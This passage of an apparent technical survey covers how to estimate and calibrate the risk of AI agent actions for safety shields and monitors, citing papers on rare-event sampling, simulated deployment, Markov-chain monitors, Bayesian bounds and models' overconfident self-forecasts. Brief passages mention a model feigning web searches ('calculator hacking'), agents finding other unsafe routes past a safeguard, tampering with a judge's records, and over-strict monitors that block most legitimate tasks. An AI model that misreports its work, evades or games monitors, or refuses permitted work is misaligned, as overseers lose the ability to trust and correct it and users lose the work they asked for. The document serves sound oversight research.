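An estimator can also meet the condition while badly underestimating the risk of some calls. Suppose it gives 0.5% to each of 1,000 calls. Of these, 950 are reads, which lead to a violation 0.01% of the time, and 50 are deletions, which do so 10% of the time. The expected number of violations is 0.095 + 5, or 0.51% of calls. This is under a 1% limit, and the estimates are almost perfectly calibrated, but one deletion in ten destroys something the user wanted. If the next project has as many deletions as reads, the violation rate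 rises to about 5% while the estimates stay at 0.5%.

The remedy is to check the condition separately for each kind of action, with a limit suited to the harm it can do. The position within a run may matter too. Lin and colleagues found that pooling all the steps of their agents' runs could hide overconfidence that appeared only late in a run. But each split leaves fewer outcomes per group, and checking risk estimates for rare violations takes many outcomes.

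### How many outcomes are enough

Suppose a shield has executed *n* calls without a violation. If the true violation rate were δ, the chance of this would be (1 − δ)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below δ, the company needs *n* to be large enough that this chance is at most 5%.

| Limit | Calls needed with no violation | With one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
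| 0.02% | about 15,000 | about 23,700 |

Dividing 3 by the limit gives a quick approximation of the middle column. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which tests when to trust an image classifier, uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which works for any number of violations. With *k* violations among *m* executed calls, the upper bound on the rate is the 95% quantile of a Beta(*k* + 1, *m* − *k*) distribution, which most statistics software can compute. For the 31 violations among 9,500 calls in the storage example, the bound is about 0.44%, so the company can claim a rate under 1%. For the group with estimates of 1%, where 15 of 1,500 calls led to a violation, the bound is about 1.5%, so the company can't make that claim for that group alone.

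A test of 299 calls is the minimum, and a good shield will often fail it. If the true rate is 0.5%, half the limit, the chance of 299 harmless calls in a row is only 22%. A shield would need a true rate of about 0.035% to pass nine times out of ten.

The calculation also assumes that the calls are independent. Deletions in the same task can go wrong together, as in the earlier case of the misread date format, and 299 deletions could come from six tasks of 50 deletions each. Counting tasks is safer, but 299 tasks of 50 actions each come to almost 15,000 calls.

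Testing many thresholds on the same data weakens the claim further. If the company tries 20 thresholds and keeps one that passes, that threshold may have passed by luck. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) scans many thresholds with bounds meant for a single one, so it claims no guarantee. *ShiftGuard* uses bounds that hold for all its candidates at once. The simplest way to get such bounds is to divide the 5% chance of error among the company's 20 thresholds, which raises the requirement for a 1% limit from 299 harmless calls to 597.

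Even if all 50 deletions in the earlier example were harmless, that would show only that the rate of harmful deletions is below 5.8%. To claim a rate below 0.02%, the limit when a deletion could lose a $10,000 folder, the company would need about 15,000 deletions, all known to be harmless.

### Getting more from fewer outcomes

A company can focus its review on the calls that could do the most damage. Suppose it has records of 19,000 reads and 1,000 deletions, and staff can check 2,000 of them. A random sample would include about 100 deletions. If staff instead check all 1,000 deletions and a random 1,000 of the reads, they cover ten times as many deletions. They can then estimate the overall violation rate by counting each checked read 19 times. This estimate is correct on average as long as every call had a known, nonzero chance of being checked. It can still be unstable, because a single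 violation among the checked reads adds almost 0.1 percentage points to the rate. It also misses any violations in kinds of calls that the company assumes are harmless and never checks.

Importance sampling applies the same idea to a language model's outputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, as in ordinary tests, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. To avoid so much sampling, they altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. This matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

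The method fails if the altered model rarely finds one of the ways to do harm. Suppose an agent can cause a loss by misreading a date or by obeying an old note in a file, each with a probability of 0.1%. The altered model misreads dates half the time but obeys the note in only one run in 10,000. With 500 samples, the estimate is usually about 0.1%, half the true total. On the rare occasions when the model does obey the note, that one sample adds two percentage points to the estimate. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this under-coverage. They trained the altered model with a penalty that keeps it close to the original, and tested it on events as rare as one in a billion. On GPT-2, a small and old model, with 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error was 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16, for events rarer than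 one in ten million.

Other researchers do not use an altered model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model and keep shifting sampling effort toward unfinished answers that look likely to end in the rare event. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapt sampling methods from physics and chemistry.

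These methods all estimate how often a model produces a particular output. A shield needs the probability that a given call does harm, which also depends on the files, accounts and services the call touches. Rare-event sampling can supply dangerous calls for a test set, but someone still has to determine what each call would do. A model trained to predict violations faces the same shortage of data because, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues point out, an event with probability μ occurs about once in every 1/μ ordinary runs.

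### Simulated environments

A simulation can supply outcomes without real damage. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a randomly chosen user message, and had a new model write the next response. An automated grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and they compared these counts with those from real use after the new model's release.

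The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones, but some were much further off. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The real rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times higher. If a shield underestimated risk by the same factor, about 2% of the calls it rated near a 0.1% limit would be violations. Overall, the predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, though they did better for most kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed substantially.

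Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments. With a perfect copy of the environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Tools are especially hard to copy because their responses depend on files and services outside the conversation. In a separate test on coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools. Another model, shown a real run and a simulated one, mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the imitating model had the original run, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

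A simulated run can look real without having realistic consequences, however. A simulation that tests the storage shield would need a trash folder that empties itself after 30 days and backups that fail as often as the real ones. Simulation also has the sample-size problem, since a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

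### Extrapolating beyond the test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, which can be tiny but above zero even if no sampled answer shows it. They then extrapolate how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

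Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 0.1% have probabilities of at least 10⁻⁵. The size of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 5, a factor of 5/6. The method assumes that it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in rarity, to about 4.2 and then 3.5. The riskiest query in 100,000 would then have a probability of about 10⁻³·⁵, or 0.03%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

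When 900 queries were used to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across the misuse tests, the forecasting method underestimated the worst query's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries. The forecasts were checked only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the set of test queries.

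The method assumes that queries in use come from the same distribution as those in the test, but small differences in wording can change the risk a great deal. When Angell and colleagues reworded 309 harmful requests without trying to trick the model, the estimated probability of a harmful answer changed by several orders of magnitude for some requests. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19%. An agent's risk could depart from the trend by just as much when its instructions are phrased in a new way.

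### Repairing the numbers

Sometimes the estimates put calls in a good order but are too high or too low. Past outcomes can then correct them. Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999, turns a score *s* into a probability with an S-shaped curve:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*))

A program chooses *a* and *b* to make the recorded outcomes as likely as possible. Because the method fits only two numbers, it works with fairly little data, but it depends on the risk following such a curve. When harm is rare, there are few violations at low scores, so the assumed shape of the curve largely determines the estimates in that range, where the limit usually lies.

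Isotonic regression assumes only that the risk never falls as the score rises. It sorts the calls by score and merges neighbouring groups whose observed rates are in the wrong order. Suppose 1,000 calls with a score of 0.1% include five violations, and 1,000 with a score of 0.2% include three. The observed rate falls from 0.5% to 0.3%, so the method gives all 2,000 calls a risk of 0.4%. If the 2,000 lowest-scoring calls include no violations, it gives them a risk of zero. The data support only an upper bound of 0.15%, which a shield should use instead.

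In the storage table, the observed rates already rise with the estimates, so isotonic regression would replace the estimates of 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20% with the observed rates of 0.2%, 1%, 2% and 11%. A shield with a 2% limit would then allow 400 more calls, and one with a 0.1% limit would block every call. The new estimates match the old outcomes by construction, so the company needs fresh outcomes to test them.

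Neither method improves the ranking. Platt scaling keeps every pair of calls in the same order as long as *a* is positive. Isotonic regression never reverses a pair, although it can give two calls the same number. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) shows this with temperature scaling, a simpler relative of Platt scaling, applied to estimates of whether an agent had answered difficult science questions correctly. The expected calibration error fell from 0.424 to 0.139, while the discrimination score hardly changed, from 0.614 to 0.610.

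Recalibration can't separate the 950 reads from the 50 deletions when all have an estimate of 0.5%, because any curve gives equal scores equal results. The company could add the missing information by fitting separate curves for reads and deletions. The 50 deletions, about five of them violations, would be enough to raise the estimate for deletions to around 10%, and a shield with a 1% limit would then block them all. To let the 45 harmless ones through, the shield would need an estimator that can tell harmless deletions from violations.

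## Estimating risk from recorded agent runs

Records of an agent's past runs can be used to estimate risk. If the agent has often been in a similar situation, the share of those runs that ended in a violation is an estimate of the current risk. *Pro2Guard* (Wang and Sun, 2025) describes a monitor for language-model agents based on this idea. The version for ASE 2026, a software-engineering conference, calls the system ProbGuard. Unlike a shield, which checks the action an agent proposes, ProbGuard looks at the state the agent has reached and intervenes if the risk from there is too high.

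### From logs to a Markov chain

In their example, a household robot in a simulator must not switch on a microwave with a fork inside.

1. Run the agent on many tasks and save the sequence of states in each run.
2. Turn each state into answers to a few yes/no questions, called predicates. Two are enough here: is the fork in the microwave, and is the microwave on? The answers form a code. 00 means neither, 10 means that the fork is inside but the microwave is off, and 11 is the violation. The code ignores everything else in the kitchen.
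3. Count how often each code follows each other code. If 10 came up 20 times and 11 followed six times, the estimated chance of that move is 30%. These chances form a Markov chain, which is a Markov decision process without the actions.
4. Add a small constant to the count of every move that the designers consider possible. Without this step, called Laplace smoothing, a possible move that never occurred in the logs would get a probability of zero.
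5. Have a model checker compute the risk of each code, meaning the chance that the agent reaches the violation at some point after it.
6. While the agent works, look up the current code and intervene if the chance of staying safe is below a threshold θ.

Step 5 solves one equation for each code *s*:

risk(*s*) = Σ *P*(*s* → *s*′) · risk(*s*′)

The sum runs over all codes *s*′ that can come next. The violation has a risk of 1 and a finished task has a risk of 0. Suppose that from 00 the agent puts the fork in the microwave 10% of the time and otherwise finishes the task. From 10 it switches the microwave on 30% of the time, takes the fork out again 10% of the time and otherwise finishes. Then risk(10) = 0.3 + 0.1 · risk(00) and risk(00) = 0.1 · risk(10), so the risk is about 30% from 10 and 3% from 00.

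Wang and Sun's own chain for this hazard puts the risk at 4% at the start and 34% once the fork is inside. With a risk limit of 5%, the monitor lets the agent begin and intervenes when the fork goes in, before anything dangerous has happened. It can stop the agent, ask the user, or re-prompt the agent by telling it why the state is risky and asking it to reconsider.

Because the risk depends only on the code, the monitor can compute all the risks in advance and look them up. This cut the delay per decision from about 430 milliseconds to between 5 and 29 milliseconds.

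The threshold θ is the minimum allowed probability of staying safe, so θ = 0.9 corresponds to a risk limit of 0.1. The figures below are risk limits.

### What the monitor prevented and what it cost

The household tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on tasks that can end in a hazard. Wang and Sun compared the monitor with AgentSpec, an earlier system whose hand-written rules usually take effect only when a violation is imminent.

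| Safeguard | Unsafe runs | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| AgentSpec rules | 19.79% | 59.38% |
| Stop if risk exceeds 0.1 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Stop if risk exceeds 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop if risk exceeds 0.7 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Re-prompt if risk exceeds 0.1 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest stopping rule prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but the agent finished only about one task in ten. Re-prompting preserved most of the completed tasks but left five times as many unsafe runs as stopping. With limits of 0.5 and 0.7, the monitor did worse than the hand-written rules on both measures.

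The 2025 version reports that re-prompting enforced safety on 65.37% of unsafe tasks with 80.4% task completion. Both percentages are relative to the unprotected agent. The unprotected agent completed 59.38% of runs and the re-prompted agent completed 47.74%, or 80.4% as many. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, cites the 65.37% as a reduction in unsafe actions, although it counts whole runs. The review gives seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest certainty rating because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

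The 2.60% unsafe rate is a share of all runs, including those the monitor stopped. If the estimates are calibrated, at most 10% of the runs that the monitor never stops should end unsafely. Only 10.42% of runs finished. If the monitor stopped every run that neither finished nor became unsafe, it let at most 13% of runs continue, and about one in five of those ended unsafely, which is twice the limit. If many runs failed for other reasons, that share was lower. The table doesn't show how many did.

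### Are the estimates calibrated?

Wang and Sun also tested the monitor on a simulated self-driving car, where the violations were collisions and breaches of traffic law. The 2025 version reports how often the monitor predicted the violation and how early. The 2026 version also reports false alarms.

| Risk limit | Scenarios with the violation predicted | Warning time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
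| 0.3 (θ = 0.7) | 7 of 7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |
| 0.5 (θ = 0.5) | 7 of 7 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 (θ = 0.3) | 1 of 7 | 0.35 seconds | 0% |

With a limit of 0.3, the monitor seems to have raised an alarm on every drive, which is enough to predict every violation and give the earliest possible warning. For example, in one left turn, the chain estimates the collision risk at 42% when the road ahead is clear and the car is moving, 47% when the road is clear and the car is almost stationary, and 57% when an oncoming vehicle has right of way. All three are above 0.3, so the monitor raises an alarm whatever the car does.

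A monitor can raise false alarms on every harmless drive even if its estimates are calibrated. If 45% of left turns in the test end in a collision, a calibrated estimate at the start of each turn is 45%, so a monitor with a limit of 30% will raise an alarm on every turn, including those that end safely.

The estimates can only be calibrated if at least 43% of the test drives ended in a violation. A calibrated alarm at a limit of 0.5 is right at least half the time, so false alarms can't outnumber correct ones. If *p* is the share of drives that end in a violation and 75% of the harmless drives set off an alarm, false alarms occur in 0.75 × (1 − *p*) of all drives. Correct alarms occur in at most *p* of them, so 0.75 × (1 − *p*) can be at most *p*, which gives the 43% minimum.

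The risk estimates may have been accurate in the driving tests, since Wang and Sun built those tests from scenarios already known to produce violations. If so, the same estimates would be far too high in ordinary traffic, where nearly every drive ends safely. The 2026 version calls the predictions well calibrated without testing this.

The test would be fairly easy because a chain with 16 codes produces only 16 different estimates, which can serve as the groups for a reliability diagram.

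### The guarantee and the 30 runs

Wang and Sun offer a guarantee of the kind called "probably approximately correct". With enough recorded runs, the risk computed from the learned chain is within ε of the true risk, except with a small probability η. The 2025 version requires this many visits to each code:

*n* ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2*m*/η) · [¼ − (|½ − *p̂*| − ⅔ε)²]

Here *m* is the number of codes and *p̂* is the observed share of visits followed by a particular move. The required number of visits is largest for moves that happen about half the time. In Wang and Sun's example, the chain has ten codes, ε is 0.05 and η is 0.01. A code with a *p̂* of 0.2 then needs 1,087 visits, so if it has only 400, the company would have to keep collecting runs.

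Small errors in the learned chain's move probabilities can cause a large error in the computed risk. Suppose an agent can stay in one code for a long time, and at each step it has a 0.1% chance of moving to the violation and a 0.1% chance of finishing. Half of these runs end in a violation. If the learned chain has 0.05% and 0.15% instead, each probability is off by only 0.05 percentage points, but the computed risk is 25%, which is 25 points too low. The 2026 version therefore raises the requirement by a factor that depends on how strongly the chain magnifies small errors.

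Wang and Sun calculate that an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence requires between 185 and 1,016 runs for the driving models and between 530 and 100,000 for the household models. They used 30, so the guarantee doesn't cover the models behind the results above. With 30 runs, even a direct count of unsafe runs is only guaranteed to be within about 0.25 of the true rate at the same confidence.

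An error of 0.1 would be too large for most shields. To be sure that the true risk is at most 1%, the company would need an estimate of −9% or less, which is impossible, so a shield that relied on the guarantee would block every action. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes roughly a hundred times as many runs, which means between 53,000 and ten million for the household models.

With so few runs, smoothing can determine the estimate of a rare move. Suppose the agent has been in code 10 twenty times and never switched the microwave on, and designers consider two next codes possible. If the smoothing constant is 1, the estimated chance of the violation at the next step is 1/22, or 4.5%. The agent would need about 100 harmless visits in total to bring this down to 1%. With a constant of 0.1, the same 20 visits give an estimate of about 0.5%.

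### What the chain leaves out

The guarantee assumes that the agent's behaviour is a Markov chain over the chosen codes. If the predicates omit something important, the risk estimate will be wrong, and more data will make it more precise without correcting it.

Suppose the storage agent's predicates record whether it is about to delete a folder but not whether a backup exists. Nine folders in ten have a backup. Deleting a folder causes a permanent loss 0.1% of the time if it has a backup and 20% of the time if it doesn't. Both kinds of deletion have the same code, so even with unlimited data the chain gives both a risk of 2.1%. A shield with a 5% limit would allow them all, including those with a 20% risk.

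The agent's reasons are also missing. A robot that put the fork in the microwave because the user asked for a hot fork will probably switch the microwave on next, while one that was tidying up probably won't. Wang and Sun reduce this problem by learning a separate chain for each task or environment, but each chain needs its own recorded runs, which a new task doesn't have.

The chain also contains no actions. It describes what this agent usually does from a given state, so it gives the same risk estimate whichever call the agent proposes next. If the storage agent wrongly deletes a folder in one of every 20 visits to some code, and nothing else goes wrong, every call from that code gets a risk of 5%. A monitor with a 1% limit stops the agent there even if the proposed call only lists files. A monitor with a 10% limit allows the deletion, and the damage shows up in the next state, when it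 is too late to prevent it.

This matters less for the microwave, where the hazard takes several steps to build up and the monitor can intervene in between. But many harms in software need only one call. A designer could add a yes/no predicate for the proposed call, such as whether it deletes anything permanently. The estimate would then depend on the action, but each added predicate can double the number of codes, and each code needs enough visits. The 2025 version didn't test office assistants or coding agents because their benchmarks vary too little from run to run.

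Finally, the agent's behaviour can change. A chain learned from GPT-4o-mini gives little information about another model. The monitor can also change behaviour, because an agent may respond to a re-prompt by doing something it never did in the logs. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that handle customer transactions, in which a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. Logs from agents without the safeguard would not have included many of these actions.

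### Acting on a cautious hypothesis

The smoothed estimate of 4.5% is a Bayesian average of all possible values for the chance of that move, each weighted by how probable it makes the 20 harmless visits. It assumes that all values were equally plausible beforehand. Under the same assumption, there is a 5% chance that the true value is above 13%.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose acting on a cautious hypothesis instead of the average over hypotheses. A hypothesis is a complete account of how the environment produces observations, including how likely each action is to cause harm. The hypotheses start with weights that add up to 1. After each observation, a program multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of that observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again.

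Suppose the storage agent wants to delete a folder and three hypotheses remain, with invented numbers.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Risk of permanent loss |
|---|---|---|
| The trash keeps everything for 30 days | 90% | 0.1% |
| Large files skip the trash | 9% | 5% |
| Shared folders skip the trash | 1% | 40% |

The weighted average risk is 0.94%, so a shield with a 1% limit allows the deletion. The cautious rule ranks the hypotheses from highest to lowest weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least λ times the total weight of the hypotheses up to and including it. Bengio and colleagues write α for λ. The rule then uses the highest risk among the hypotheses it kept. With λ = 0.5, it keeps only the first hypothesis, and the risk is 0.1%. With λ = 0.05, it also keeps the second, and the risk is 5%. With λ = 0.005, it keeps all three, and the risk is 40%.

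If λ is less than η times the true hypothesis's starting weight, then with probability at least 1 − η, the cautious estimate is at least as high as the true risk for every action at every time.

The proof relies on a property of Bayesian updating. Unlucky observations can lower the true hypothesis's weight, but the chance that it ever falls below η times its starting value is at most η. Unless that happens, its weight stays above λ. The weights sum to 1, so any hypothesis with a weight above λ passes the cut-off. The rule therefore keeps the true hypothesis, and the highest risk among the hypotheses it keeps is at least the true risk.

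The observations don't have to be independent, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it sees next. Bengio and colleagues have a simpler rule for independent data, which uses the hypothesis with the highest product of weight and risk. In the example, that is the second hypothesis, at 5%. This rule gives a valid bound after enough observations, but the theorem doesn't specify how many.

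They also prove a weaker bound for dependent data. It equals the highest product of weight and risk, divided by η times the true hypothesis's starting weight. If that weight was 1% and η is 5%, the bound in the example is 0.0045 / 0.0005 = 9, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

### What the bound assumes

The list of hypotheses must include the true one, with a starting weight above zero. Nobody can write such a list for a company's live systems, just as nobody can list their states. Bengio and colleagues note that if the true hypothesis is missing and the data are independent, the weights will concentrate on the hypotheses closest to the truth. But "closest" here means best at predicting the observations, and those hypotheses can still be wrong about harm if harm is rare.

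Even with a complete list of hypotheses, the designer has to choose λ without knowing how much weight the true one started with. If there are a million hypotheses with equal weights and η is 5%, λ must be below 0.00000005. The rule then keeps almost every hypothesis that the observations haven't ruled out, and it blocks an action if even one of them gives that action a high risk.

Faulty labels can also shift weight toward the wrong hypothesis. Suppose one hypothesis describes when harm occurs, and another describes when the company's judge records harm. Both fit the data equally well until the judge makes its first mistake, after which the data favour the second. Bengio and colleagues point out that with a small enough λ, the rule will very probably keep both hypotheses until that first mistake. If the hypothesis about real harm counts tampering with the records as harmful, the shield can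 try to stop an agent from tampering for the first time. This doesn't help if the judge makes mistakes from the start without any tampering.

### The cost in blocked actions

Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions. A hidden pattern of ten zeros and ones determines the average payoff of each action, and all 1,024 possible patterns start with equal weight. A payoff above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the game, so the most rewarding actions are also the most dangerous. Each game lasts at most 25 steps. These conditions are far more favorable than a real agent would have, because the true pattern is always among the 1,024 candidates and a computer can update all the weights exactly.

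With λ close to zero, the rule blocked almost every action, and there were few explosions and little reward. With λ close to 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a shield that uses the average risk, though sometimes with more explosions and less reward.

The guarantee applies only at small, cautious values of λ. Each pattern's starting weight is 1/1,024, so for η = 5%, λ has to be below about 0.00005. For any λ above about 0.001, the theorem gives no guarantee.

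In a separate test with no blocking, Bengio and colleagues compared the rule's estimates with the true risks. When λ was large, the estimates were too high more often than the theorem requires. But they were usually too low for actions with a true risk of 50%, so most of the overestimates came from less dangerous actions. A company that checks only how often its estimates are too high could therefore miss the underestimates that lead to harm.

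Even a shield given the true pattern allowed many explosions when its limit was 0.1, because the risks add up over a game's 25 steps.

Bengio and colleagues list limiting the over-caution as an open problem, and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless actions to the agent. Computing the weights is another open problem, because no program can update every hypothesis about a real environment. They propose training a neural network in advance to produce plausible hypotheses quickly, and using partial explanations of what could go wrong instead of complete accounts of the environment. The bound doesn't cover the errors the network would make, and an agent might learn to propose harmful actions that the network rates as safe.

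## How well language models forecast their own success

A company with too few recorded runs to fit a Markov chain can use a language model to estimate the risk instead. The model's training text covers many file systems and customer accounts, so it may flag a dangerous command that never appeared in the company's logs. A shield would need these estimates to be calibrated, but most of the evidence on calibration concerns forecasts of whether an agent will succeed at its task, rather than estimates of risk.

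### Ways to get a probability from a model

The simplest way to get a language model's forecast of its own success is to ask for it. A prompt can tell the agent to end each step with its chance of success from 0 to 100, which takes one extra line and works with any model. In their review of the field, Lin and colleagues report that the answers depend on how the question is worded. Models tend to give high, round numbers and may adjust them to what the questioner seems to want.

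Token probabilities are another source of confidence estimates. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every token it could write next. The average probability of the tokens in an answer can serve as a score. Researchers can also show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true, and use the probability of the word "True" as the score. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues tried this in 2022 and also trained models to predict which questions they could answer. Their work concerned single questions, but later studies of agents build on it.

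A program can also sample several answers and measure how often they agree. If four out of five samples give the same answer, the confidence is 80%. With free text, the program first has to group answers that mean the same thing. Grouping is harder for actions, because two different database queries may return the same result, and the same call may do different things before and after the data changes. Taking five samples at each of 50 steps requires 250 calls to the model, and a program can't repeat whole runs if each one deletes files. Agreement can also mislead a shield, because all five samples may propose the same wrong deletion.

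A researcher with access to a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, can train a small classifier on them. The classifier takes little enough compute to run at every step, but companies that rent a model usually can't see its activations. Lin and colleagues found no study of whether a classifier trained on factual questions also works for actions in long runs.

Finally, a developer can train the model itself to state better probabilities, by rewarding it when its stated confidence matches the outcome.

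### Forecasts before, during and after a coding task

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested models' stated chances of success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change about 107 lines across four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. Newer models have since replaced all three.

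For each attempt, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read the files but not run code. Kaddour and colleagues asked for the estimate before the task began, at three points along the way, and after the agent had written its solution. In a final version, they told the model to look for bugs in the finished solution before giving its estimate.

The table shows the average forecast, with the discrimination score in brackets.

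| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Forecast before the task | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| Forecast after the task | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| Forecast after a bug search | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

Every average forecast is far above the actual success rate. A forecaster that answers 50% for every task gets a Brier score of 0.25, and none of the nine sets of forecasts in the table did better. The best was Claude's after the bug search, at 0.26.

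The forecasts also erred more toward overconfidence than underconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the forecasts for successful tasks were below 30%.

For all three models, forecasts made before the task distinguished successes from failures slightly better than ordinary forecasts made afterwards, even though the model had less information. The differences are small, and Claude's score before the task could plausibly be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.78. Three comparisons would also all point the same way one time in four by chance. But Kaddour and colleagues plausibly suggest that the difference arises because a finished solution looks convincing. In one task, the model had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Beforehand it gave a 45% chance of success, because it wasn't sure of the exact name of an option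 in the browser's engine. After seeing a tidy solution it gave 82%, but the solution failed.

Confidence usually fell while the agent worked, in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points, compared with 38 in failed runs), so a monitor that stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped somewhat more of the successful ones.

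### What the bug search added

Asking reviewers to look for bugs reduced overconfidence for every model tested. In one task, a one-line fix failed after an ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25%, because it traced the data further and found that a later function would drop the new field.

But most of the tasks failed, so any change that lowers all the forecasts will improve calibration, even if it adds no information. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the forecasts fell on successful and failed tasks. GPT's fell by 11 points on successful tasks and 12 on failed ones. Platt scaling of the ordinary forecasts gave a calibration error of 0.01, against 0.30 for the bug search. The discrimination score was only 0.58, so most of that improvement must come from moving every forecast towards the 35% base rate.

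For the other two models, the search seems to have added information. Gemini's forecasts fell by 5 points on successful tasks and 18 on failed ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. Neither difference was statistically significant with 100 tasks. The search raised the cost of each forecast from $0.23 to $0.52.

Asking several models does not by itself make the forecasts reliable. Before the task, all three models' estimates of success were on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, and their shared prediction was right only 13% of the time. After a bug search, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right in 38% of those cases.

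Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, likewise found that every model they tested was overconfident, though most were better than chance at ranking tasks by how likely they were to succeed. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this ranking, except among Claude models. The models' choices of which tasks to attempt were roughly rational given their forecasts, so the bad decisions came from the forecasts. Some models, but not all, became less overconfident after they were shown their own failures.

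On multi-step tasks, however, Barkan and colleagues found that several models became more overconfident during a run, while in Kaddour and colleagues' test confidence fell. The results may differ because the two comparisons include different runs. Suppose 60 of 100 runs succeed within ten steps and the other 40 fail after 30 steps. An agent that estimates a 60% chance of success at every step is calibrated at step 5. At step 20, only the runs that will fail are still going, so its estimate is 60 points too high. Kaddour and colleagues avoided this effect by asking for estimates at fixed fractions of each run's length, so every run counted at every point. A shield can't do that, because a run's length isn't known until it ends.

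### Comparing signals on the same runs

Lin and colleagues compared several methods on the same runs. In one test, an agent answered 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one article. In another, agents carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation, with up to 50 steps per run. At each step, the agent stated the probability that its current action was right and the probability that it would eventually succeed.

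The baseline is a formula that uses only the number of steps taken so far. Each cell gives the calibration error, followed by the discrimination score in brackets.

| Signal | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of success | 0.125 (0.59) | 0.209 (0.53) | 0.650 (0.29) |
| The same, after isotonic regression | 0.028 (0.59) | 0.008 (0.55) | under 0.001 (0.50) |
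| Product of the confidences in each step | 0.084 (0.63) | 0.193 (0.73) | 0.093 (0.66) |
| Number of steps taken | 0.046 (0.56) | 0.021 (0.76) | 0.009 (0.77) |

On ALFWorld, the step count predicted success better than the agent's stated confidence, because failing runs tend to continue until the step limit. Llama's stated confidence was usually higher in the runs that failed, so it ranked runs worse than chance. Isotonic regression can't reverse an order, so it flattened Llama's forecasts to a constant 11%, the average success rate over all steps. Like forecaster A in the ten-call example, the flattened forecast is nearly perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish runs that will succeed from runs that will fail.

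On HotpotQA, the difference between the agent's forecast and the step count was small enough that it could be due to chance. Correcting the forecasts there with only 25 labelled runs usually improved their calibration, and with 200 it almost always did. More labels did not improve discrimination.

Lin and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, against 66% for Qwen, but Gemini's calibration error was twice as large. Gemini's forecasts were too high at every step.

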